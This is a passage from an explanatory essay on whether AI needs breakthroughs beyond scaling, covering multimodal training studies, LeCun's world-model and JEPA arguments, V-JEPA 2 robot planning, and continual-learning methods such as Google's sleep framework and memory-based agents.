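In late fusion, a separate network called a vision encoder processes the image before the language model receives it. Developers usually train the two parts separately and then connect them, which lets them reuse a finished language model. In early fusion, one transformer handles squares and words together from its first layer. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs using 457 models trained from scratch. Given the same computing power, the two performed equally well,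 but early fusion needed fewer parameters.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, found that models did better when they trained on words and images together from the start. Models that were given images late came to rely on what they had already learned from text, much as someone might say a banana is yellow without looking at it.

### Does seeing help a model reason about text?

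Controlled studies have mostly found no general improvement in models' answers to written questions when the models also train on images. Some improvement might be expected if text lacked something essential. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares models of the same size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the text-only model scored 81.24 and the one also trained on images and sound scored 81.69. Alibaba's team concluded that the extra material neither harmed language ability nor measurably improved it.

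*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal material. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same. But the models that had trained on images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, with no picture attached, and their lead grew with model size. This is the best evidence that something learned from pictures carries over to text, though the added material also contained captions and documents, which may have helped. The multimodal models needed 4.7% to 16.9% more computing power to predict text as well as the text-only models, depending on the share of images.

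*Towards Physics* offers a reason to be careful about such gains. Its researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of text plus 50 billion tokens of images, and varied only the kind of image. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better:

| Images the model learned to generate | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colors | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
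| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Similar models have a perplexity of about 15, so the photographs made text prediction roughly 0.5% worse and the solid colors made it 1.4% better. A plain red square holds no information about how the world works, so that improvement did not come from knowledge of physics. The researchers think joint training with easy images brings some benefit without using much of the network's capacity, while photographs take up capacity needed for text.

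Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, got a slightly different result for video. With 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of other material, adding raw video left text prediction unchanged or a little better, while adding captioned images made it worse. They suspect the harm came from the captions, which differ from ordinary prose, rather than from the images. The effect of adding images is hard to detect with very little data. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), it raised a grammar score by 1.85 points on average, but with three training runs the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.67 to 5.37.

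Both Meta studies found that text helped vision much more than vision helped text, which counts against the view that text is the poorer source. This is partly because most vision tests use language, requiring the model to answer a question or draw what a prompt describes. But in *Towards Physics*, text also improved images generated without a prompt. All these models are small, and training on far more video might produce a benefit that they don't show.

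### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

Models can discuss a photograph in detail and still fail at basic visual tasks. BabyVision, a test from January 2026, has 388 visual puzzles that need almost no knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are better evidence of what kind of task was hard than of the current gap. BabyVision suggests that a model loses information when it translates a picture into words. A tangled line, for example, is hard to describe precisely enough for someone else to follow.

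A video generator can work on such a puzzle by drawing. In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3, a model trained to generate video, a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video solved the task. They called this "chain of frames", after chain of thought. Without training for these tasks, Veo 3 could outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and move a dot through a maze. Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, it solved 78% of them at least once, up from 14% for Veo 2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written out as text, but worse when it saw them as images.

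Generating ten attempts helps only if something can pick out the good one. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and the team thought the language model probably solved some of the puzzles, such as a Sudoku. A later study, MME-CoF, found that video models kept scenes consistent over short periods but were unreliable at long chains of cause and effect and at strict geometry. Video generators therefore seem useful for sketching solutions to spatial problems, but there is little sign yet that they could replace language models as general reasoners.

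### A child's eyes against the internet

LeCun doesn't think adding images as tokens is enough. In his view, most information in the real world is much less predictable than language, and coding and mathematics are among the predictable parts. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed to the lack of robots and to cars that still can't drive themselves everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. He said that understanding language "turns out to be easy", according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

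His best-known argument compares amounts of data. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. That figure is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerves at about 1 megabyte a second, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him. The total is

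16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 = 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴ and concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". In an earlier version, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, wrote down, he assumed two million nerve fibers carrying 10 bytes a second each, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest models. Other estimates of what the optic nerve carries go as low as 1 megabit a second. The answer depends almost entirely on this one number:

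| Assumed flow | Four years of seeing | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 12 times as much |
| 1 megabyte a second | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes | A little over half |
| 1 megabit a second | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | 7% |

The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a language model's training text contains, give or take a factor of ten, which is still remarkable. It doesn't show how much of that data the child needs. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of vision probably carries less new information than a byte of text. LeCun replies that a system needs this redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its input from another.

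Blind people are a harder case for LeCun. They receive no visual data and still reach general intelligence, which is why a commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* wants blind and deafblind people included in any such comparison. The example shows that vision isn't necessary, but not that text is enough, because a blind child can touch, hear, move and find out what happens when a cup falls. LeCun could drop the optic nerve from his argument and still claim that intelligence needs contact with the physical world.

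Meta trained V-JEPA 2, one of LeCun's own models, on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model has learned far less than the child about getting around a kitchen. More video alone is clearly not enough, and LeCun would agree, since he also wants to change what the model learns from it.

### Why not predict every pixel?

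A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a network has to predict a single frame. If the penalty is the squared error for each pixel, the best prediction is a half-transparent ball on both sides, which matches neither outcome. LeCun describes this blur in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). When a camera pans across a room, the model doesn't have enough information to predict what will come into view, so it predicts an average.

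Today's video generators mostly avoid the blur by producing one possible future instead of the average of many. The remaining objection is that a model that has to draw every leaf on a tree wastes capacity on details that don't affect whether a car will hit the tree. LeCun would have the model predict an abstract description that keeps the car's position and omits the leaves.

LeCun wants such a model mainly for planning, so that an agent can choose among actions by comparing their predicted results with its goal. A language model can also list actions and describe their likely results, but he doesn't trust it to predict the physics correctly.

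### The JEPA loss, step by step

The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) turns this idea into a training procedure. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to video as follows:

1. **Hide part of the clip.** The software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. **Encode what is left.** A transformer, the encoder, turns each visible block into a vector.
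3. **Encode the whole clip.** A second copy of the encoder, the teacher, processes the clip with nothing hidden.
4. **Predict.** A smaller network, the predictor, gets the vectors of the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones, and guesses the teacher's vectors for the hidden blocks.
5. **Compare.** The loss is the total difference between the guesses and the teacher's vectors.

In symbols,

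loss = ‖P(E(x), positions) − T(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the complete clip, and E, P and T are the encoder, the predictor and the teacher. The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the guess is (0.5, 0.1) and the teacher's vector is (0.6, 0.3), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

This procedure can fail through what researchers call collapse. If the encoder and teacher turn every video into the same vector, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. A pixel predictor can't collapse in this way because the pixels are fixed. V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by making the teacher's weights a slow running average of the encoder's, rather than adjusting them by gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore can't lower the loss by directly changing the target to match the prediction, and in practice this usually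 prevents collapse.

The saving comes from letting the encoder leave out details that are impossible to predict, not from having fewer numbers to predict. V-JEPA 2 describes a 256 by 256 color frame with 360,448 numbers (16 × 16 × 1,408), more than the 196,608 in the frame itself. But unpredictable details can be important. The way a dropped glass breaks is hard to predict and may matter a lot, while a scratch on a wall is easy to predict from one frame to the next and hardly ever matters.

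### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The encoder was pretrained without action labels, so it can't predict the effects of a robot's movements. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The new model predicts the encoding of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

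To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The software proposes 800 random movements, predicts the result of each and measures how far each result is from the encoding of the goal picture. It then proposes new movements similar to the best ones. After ten rounds the robot makes one movement, looks again and starts over. The team tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and compared it with Octo, an open vision-language-action model from 2024. The success rates are averages over 20 attempts:

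| Task | Octo, cup | V-JEPA 2, cup | Octo, box | V-JEPA 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 15% | 65% | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 15% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for a model trained on 62 hours of robot data and tested in an unfamiliar room. But Octo was a small model, so the results don't show that planning beats the strongest robot policies.

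The planning was also very limited. In the timed tests, the robot looked only one movement ahead. For the last task, people gave it three pictures in order: the hand holding the object, the object near its destination and the object in place. By choosing these steps, people did the part of planning that LeCun most wants a machine to do. Assran and colleagues list obstacles to planning without such pictures. Errors build up when the model predicts from its own predictions, a problem LeCun also sees in language models, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, so the team tried several positions by hand before choosing one.

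V-JEPA 2 planned faster than a generative model did. The team adapted Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video, to plan for the same robot arm. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and checked ten times as many candidates. Cosmos therefore needed 0.3 seconds per candidate and V-JEPA 2 needed 0.002, making it 150 times faster. Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing a cup, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of attempts. But Cosmos had 7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as V-JEPA 2's predictor, and nobody had reported using it to control a robot before. A smaller generator designed for planning would have made the comparison fairer.

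### LeJEPA, LeWAM and AMI Labs

The methods that prevent collapse used to be a collection of tricks that researchers tuned by hand. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced them with one extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × distance from a round cloud

The number λ sets the balance between the two. The "round cloud" is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The method checks for this shape with little computation by projecting the encodings onto random directions and comparing each projection with a bell curve. Encodings that have collapsed to a point fail the test in every direction, while those that have collapsed to a line fail in the directions across it. After a network was trained this way on the ImageNet collection of photographs without labels, a simple classifier using its frozen features identified 79% of test images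 correctly.

David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero then asked in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) whether such encodings match the real variables behind a scene, such as the angles of a robot's joints. They proved that, for a broad class of worlds, LeJEPA recovers those variables, up to a rotation, if and only if the variables are Gaussian. In that case, planning with the encodings is as good as planning with the true variables.

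The condition is hard to meet. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test with a simulated two-joint arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the encodings explained about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, as it would for an agent doing useful work, they never explained more than half. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that in practice the extra term doesn't produce a round cloud and conflicts with the prediction error. Their looser version reached the same accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The theory is more exact than most in deep learning, but so far trained models don't reach the ideal it describes.

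Planning has improved since V-JEPA 2. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy together, so that the policy proposes sensible actions and the model only has to compare them. Compared with earlier JEPAs, planning was 32 times faster, and success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve pushing or touching objects. On long tasks, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so more than half still failed.

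*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) shows how a JEPA can fail on long tasks. Bai trained a small JEPA on Super Mario Bros. It predicted the next five steps well and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal position shown in a picture. When the goal was farther into the level, Mario couldn't reliably get past the first big obstacle. A picture of the end of the level looks equally unlike every frame near the start, so the planner can't use it to tell whether Mario is getting closer. This was one hobby project, so it proves little about JEPAs in general.

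Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a different kind of imagining, which Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku worked on in November 2026. It involves working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a model predicts that steering east will take a boat 10 meters east, but an unseen current leaves the boat 3 meters south of that point. If the boat had steered north instead, then in the simplest case the current would still have pushed it 3 meters south, and it would have ended up 7 meters north of where it started. The researchers proved that a model trained only on what actually happened can't work this out by itself, however much data it has. Adding the information in the observed outcome raised the share of variation that their models explained from 38–46% to 86–96% in four simulators. This helps an agent tell a bad decision from bad luck, though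 the idea doesn't require a JEPA.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company starts with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI startup, can't release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. IBM's *Beyond language* lists manufacturers, aerospace companies and drug makers among the intended customers. LeCun says AMI's video models detect when something impossible happens on screen, but the company has published little about them. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, uses AMI as its main example of the field's secrecy. The public evidence for JEPA therefore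 still comes mostly from small research models.

### Worlds made of pixels

Other groups build world models that do generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, creates a scene from a text prompt and lets a person or an agent walk around in it. It generates 24 frames a second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. That weakens the argument from speed, since a company with enough hardware can generate pixels without taking minutes per action. Agents can also practice in these scenes. But most jobs take much longer than a few minutes, and a scene can look convincing and still have the physics wrong.

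Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, shows that a system can combine pixel reconstruction with abstract prediction. DreamerV3 learns a compressed state from which it can reconstruct the image, so its training is generative, but it practices by predicting only compressed states, without generating frames. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps, without learning from human play. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to do so from recordings alone, practicing only inside its own world model, though it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of attempts.

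Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argues that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Dreamer suggests that this advantage is smaller during planning, when both kinds of model can use abstract states, and lies mainly in not having to learn to reconstruct details. However, reconstruction gives generative models a training target that can't collapse. Nobody has yet trained both kinds at the same large scale on the same video.

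### World models inside language models

The most direct reply to LeCun is that language models already have world models, because predicting text well requires them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A simple network could read the state of each square from the transformer's internal vectors with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26% for an untrained transformer. When the researchers changed a disc in this internal board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests that it was using the board and not just storing it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could recover about 90% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of Meta's Llama 2.

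Such internal models can be accurate enough for ordinary predictions and still be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but when the team reconstructed the map their answers implied, it contained nonexistent streets, with impossible angles and flyovers. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. This supports part of LeCun's complaint, since planning matters most when something unusual has happened. The transformers in both the Othello and taxi experiments were small and trained on a single kind of data, so neither result settles what a frontier model has learned.

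Transformers can also learn a world model directly from video. Tong and colleagues gave their multimodal transformer four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and trained it to predict the next view. To plan a route, the software searched 120 eight-step routes for the one whose predicted last view was closest to a goal picture. The model did this well when navigation recordings made up only 1% of its 200 billion training tokens, and adding more hardly helped, so most of the ability came from general video, images and text. It also responded sensibly to instructions unlike any in the navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!"

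This model predicts text one token at a time, which LeCun says a path to human-level AI should not do. It also generates images, although as encodings rather than raw pixels. LeCun supervised the study with three other researchers, including Saining Xie, now AMI's chief science officer.

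## Must a general intelligence keep learning after training?

LeCun wants to change what models learn from, while other researchers blame the way they learn. Models need far more practice than people, and they stop learning when the developer freezes their weights. Continual learning would address the second problem by letting a model learn from new experience after its main training and retain what it learns, without losing earlier abilities. Sample efficiency, the amount of practice a system needs to learn something, is separate, because a system could learn quickly and then stop, or keep learning slowly for years.

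### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said today's models resemble the first student because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then create more.

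Evolution could explain part of the difference, since it may have given people a lot of built-in knowledge about seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have built them in. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that AI therefore needs another age of research. The argument isn't conclusive, because mathematics and programming may rely on older abilities, such as keeping track of objects. He also declined to describe the learning principle he has in mind, so nobody else can test it.

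Sutskever also objects to the usual idea of AGI, because people lack most of the knowledge such a system is supposed to have and make up for it by learning on the job. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. By that standard, a general intelligence has to keep learning. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system that could no longer learn would still qualify if it already knew every profession. Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

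In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that agents will learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through RL. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn from its own experience. But a developer can collect such experience in a training run and then freeze the weights, whereas Sutton's OaK would never stop learning.

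### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

The usual example of poor sample efficiency compares a learner's 50 supervised hours of driving with Waymo's 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner has driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much practice, not counting simulation. *Transformer* adds that a Waymo might still inexplicably drive in circles after all that practice.

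That ratio is too high. A 16-year-old has been awake for more than 80,000 hours and has spent many of them learning how people, dogs and cars move. Sutskever thinks that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive. Also, the 200 million miles are the distance Waymo's cars have driven, much of it with passengers, and the software might have learned to drive from far fewer miles.

Waymo also has to meet a stricter standard than a driving test. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, and a company could hardly put thousands of cars on the road with that record. Waymo would need a great deal of driving to show that its cars were safer, however quickly they had learned, because there is only about one death per 80 million miles on American roads. At that rate, 200 million miles would include only two or three deaths.

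Some gap remains, because developers can also give their software a head start by pretraining it on video, and it still trains on far more than 50 hours of driving. But a fair ratio would be much smaller than 130,000.

### Why a network forgets

Even a system that learned quickly could lose old skills as it gained new ones. In Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), *Introducing Nested Learning*, two Google researchers describe this problem, catastrophic forgetting, as learning new tasks at the expense of old ones. A network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose a café uses one to predict how long an order will take:

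minutes = a × coffees + b × sandwiches

At first every order is one coffee and one sandwich, which takes 6 minutes, and the network learns a = 3 minutes per coffee and b = 3 minutes per sandwich. Then the café sells only coffee for a month, and each coffee takes 5 minutes. Gradient descent raises a to 5 but doesn't change b, because no order includes a sandwich. When sandwiches return, the network predicts 8 minutes for one coffee and one sandwich instead of 6.

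With a = 5 and b = 1, the network would have given correct answers for both kinds of order, so it had enough capacity. It forgot because nothing in the new training penalized mistakes on old orders. Mixing in some of those orders would have led it to these values. Developers can do the same with a language model, but this rehearsal takes more compute as the amount of old material grows.

Learning within the context window avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. A model can learn a new rule from a few examples in its prompt, but it loses the rule when the session ends. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients remember their lives before the illness but can't form new lasting memories.

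### Fast and slow memories

Google researchers have been working on memory that lasts longer than a prompt but can still change. Titans, a design they published at the end of 2024, contains a small network that updates its weights as the model processes text, and updates them more when the text is surprising.

*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a series of memories. In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper's Hope architecture combines a version of Titans with several feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The fast blocks adapt to new material, and the slow ones keep what they have learned for longer.

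This only postpones forgetting, according to Behrouz and colleagues, because Hope has to fit everything into the same number of parameters. *Nested Learning* likewise calls forgetting a natural consequence of limited capacity. The café network forgot with capacity to spare, however, so more parameters can't be the whole solution. The sleep framework, which Google announced in October 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, adds fresh parameters and also has the model rehearse. It works like this:

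1. While awake, the model reads new material and stores it in its fast blocks.
2. When a fast block is due for an update, the software calculates the change but doesn't apply it yet.
3. The software activates a small set of unused parameters in the next slower block. It trains only these, until the model with the pending change behaves like the model without it.
4. It then applies the change and clears temporary parameters from the fast block so that the model can reuse them.
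5. Finally, the model "dreams". It writes its own practice examples, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched on so that unrelated subjects mix. The software selects promising examples, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for those that improved the copy.

The third step protects old knowledge by freezing the old parameters while the new ones are trained. In practice, the new parameters can be in the network from the start but switched off, so a model that goes through enough sleep phases could run out of them.

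Dreaming builds on SEAL, a method described by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). A model using SEAL writes its own training material, chooses settings such as the learning rate, and then trains on the material with those settings. In MIT News, Adam Zweiger compares the material to a study sheet, which the model learns to write well because good sheets lead to better scores.

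Search Engine Journal describes four kinds of test in Google's announcement. The results were:

| Test | With sleep | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to translate unfamiliar languages, one after another | Almost no loss on earlier languages | Ordinary fine-tuning and learning in context forgot them |
| Finding facts in very long texts | Nearly perfect up to 10 million tokens | Titans got much worse beyond 1 million |
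| Recalling facts from 200 passages | 46.2% | SEAL: 43.2% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 8-billion-parameter model | 79.2% | Self-distillation: 76.6% |

A version with 1.7 billion parameters scored 53.2% on the mathematics test. The mathematics gain of 2.6 percentage points is small, equal to less than one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The translation result is the most relevant to forgetting. On the recall test, the model still got more than half the questions wrong, although language models can answer most such questions when the passage is in the prompt.

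Behrouz and colleagues also tested whether Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters could learn new categories of text without confusing the old ones. Hope with sleep-time consolidation did better than Hope alone, so moving memories into fresh parameters seems to help beyond what updating blocks at different rates achieves. But these models are all small, and Google hasn't reported how much computing power a sleep cycle takes. If it takes nearly as much as retraining, the method will have little practical advantage.

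### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, a language model improved itself without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace. The software blocked gradient descent. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit, before choosing whether to submit the edit.

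The best session raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports eight sessions under this procedure, five of which ended with the model withdrawing its edit. The three edits it submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the 0.5-point gain was too small to be statistically significant.

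Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, although Fan and colleagues say that the model kept getting better over the sessions. The three gains did come in rising order, but three unrelated gains would do that one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful change to itself, but it doesn't show that learning accumulates. Testing that would require starting the second session from the weights that the first one produced and checking that the earlier gain survived.

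The edits may not have taught the model any mathematics either. The original model sometimes got stuck, in one case repeating a sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The instructions were to make an edit that reduced such failures, and after the successful edits fewer answers ran out of tokens. A related experiment at MIT supports this interpretation. According to The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by stopping endless repetition. It could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

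Even so, repairing a fault is useful, and the ability to do it seems to depend on model size. On the same task, the family's 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves. The 27-billion-parameter model also partly repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote a few rows of weights with noise. The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on image tests, though the model had used only written problems to find the repair.

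### Would good notes be enough?

A model whose weights are frozen might compensate for this with stored notes, as a person with anterograde amnesia can with a notebook. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning without constant changes to its weights if it manages its stored experience well. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) includes this in its definition of continual learning, which covers lasting changes to the harness as well as to the weights.

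Notes have practical advantages over weight updates. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that every weight update requires training equipment, risks forgetting, and calls for new evaluation and safety testing. In its experiments, one model could use memories that another had built. A person can also read and correct a note, whereas removing a single false fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest is still unsolved.

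*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes the opposing case. It cites a finding that models which accepted 128,000 tokens stopped making good use of additional text after about 20,000. Newer models accept much more, but length remains a problem for an agent that works for a long time. If an agent reads and writes a million tokens a day, it will process 250 million in a year of 250 working days. Most of that has to stay outside the context, so the agent needs to know what to write down and when to look it up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* warns that stores of notes also fill up with irrelevant and mistaken entries as they grow.

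Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how well frontier models learn this way. They gave agents series of related tasks in six fields, such as answering questions about a database with confusing column names. They scored how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

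The benchmark measures gain as the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves through experience, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1% at about $18 per run, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% at about $63. Another memory system, Mem0, matched the gain from the full history. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and in the database task they also had to discard what they knew when the tables changed halfway through. The benchmark didn't test whether updating the agents' weights would have worked better.

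### Notes against weight updates

Researchers at Apple made that comparison on a smaller model. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a total of 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a set of simulated apps. The agent attempted each task before learning from it, so its score measured what it had learned from earlier ones. It could keep earlier attempts in context, train its weights with GRPO, or do both. The average success rates, using the best way of choosing what to keep, were:

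| Kept in context | Frozen weights | Weights trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Successful earlier attempts | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context helped more than twice as much as training. Adding GRPO to context gained only another 2.2 points and didn't help on every series of tasks. With past attempts to look at, the agent no longer had to search for how each app worked, but it became careless, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. With GRPO added, it went back to checking its work.

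These results favor notes, but all the tasks in a series shared an environment, so what the agent needed was mostly information that it could copy from one task to the next. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested what happens when it isn't. Their system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules, which kept coming back with new grids. It paid for each wrong answer and for each example it asked to see. Afterward the researchers froze it and tested it on more puzzles with the same rules, and on 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. The table shows how much of its spending Qwen3.5-9B saved compared with the same system without memory:

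| What the system kept | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples it had paid for | 37% | Nothing |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3%, within the margin of error |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The model's own notes didn't help, even on familiar rules. A stored program works very well when its rule appears again but is useless for any other rule. Weight updates, by contrast, made the model better at solving unfamiliar puzzles. This is the clearest evidence so far that they can provide something notes don't.

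However, the model learned this with help from a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash, which showed it what to do in the situations it encountered, using expert guidance that the smaller model never saw. Lenton and colleagues also tried training the model with RL and on its own improved answers, but neither worked. The experiment therefore supports learning in weights more than it supports Silver and Sutton's idea of learning without a teacher. In another test, the stronger model wrote notes instead. When both models had expert guidance, these notes saved 34% on familiar rules, so good teaching helped notes too, but less than it helped learning in weights.

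*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B and found that none was best at everything. It also found that forgetting can occur without changes to the weights. GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions, improved results on financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

The study also tested the opposite problem, failing to discard outdated facts, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and others that had not. A method that trains the model to stay close to its previous version had worked best for learning three unrelated skills in turn, but it did badly on the Wikipedia facts. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did better on the changed facts but got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.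 A general continual learner would have to tell these situations apart or combine several methods.

### Retraining instead

Developers already update weights by releasing new models, often only a few months apart. On ARC-AGI-3, a frozen model can improve substantially just by keeping its reasoning between moves. If notes can hold what a model learns between releases, it may not need to change its weights while it works.

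*Continual-ARC* offers some support for this arrangement. Lenton and colleagues found that a model trained on the experience of two or four users did better on unfamiliar puzzles than one trained on a single user's experience. A company could pool experience from many customers, train on it all together and test the result before release. It could also mix in old material to prevent forgetting, which is harder for a model that updates itself in the middle of a job.

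Periodic retraining works less well when the experience is private. A hospital may not want its records in a model that other customers use, and a general release may never include a skill that only one factory needs. Such customers would need their own weight updates for skills that don't fit into notes. So far researchers have compared the two approaches on models with up to 9 billion parameters, over at most a few hundred tasks. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model over months of real work.

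## If a breakthrough is needed, how long would it take to find?

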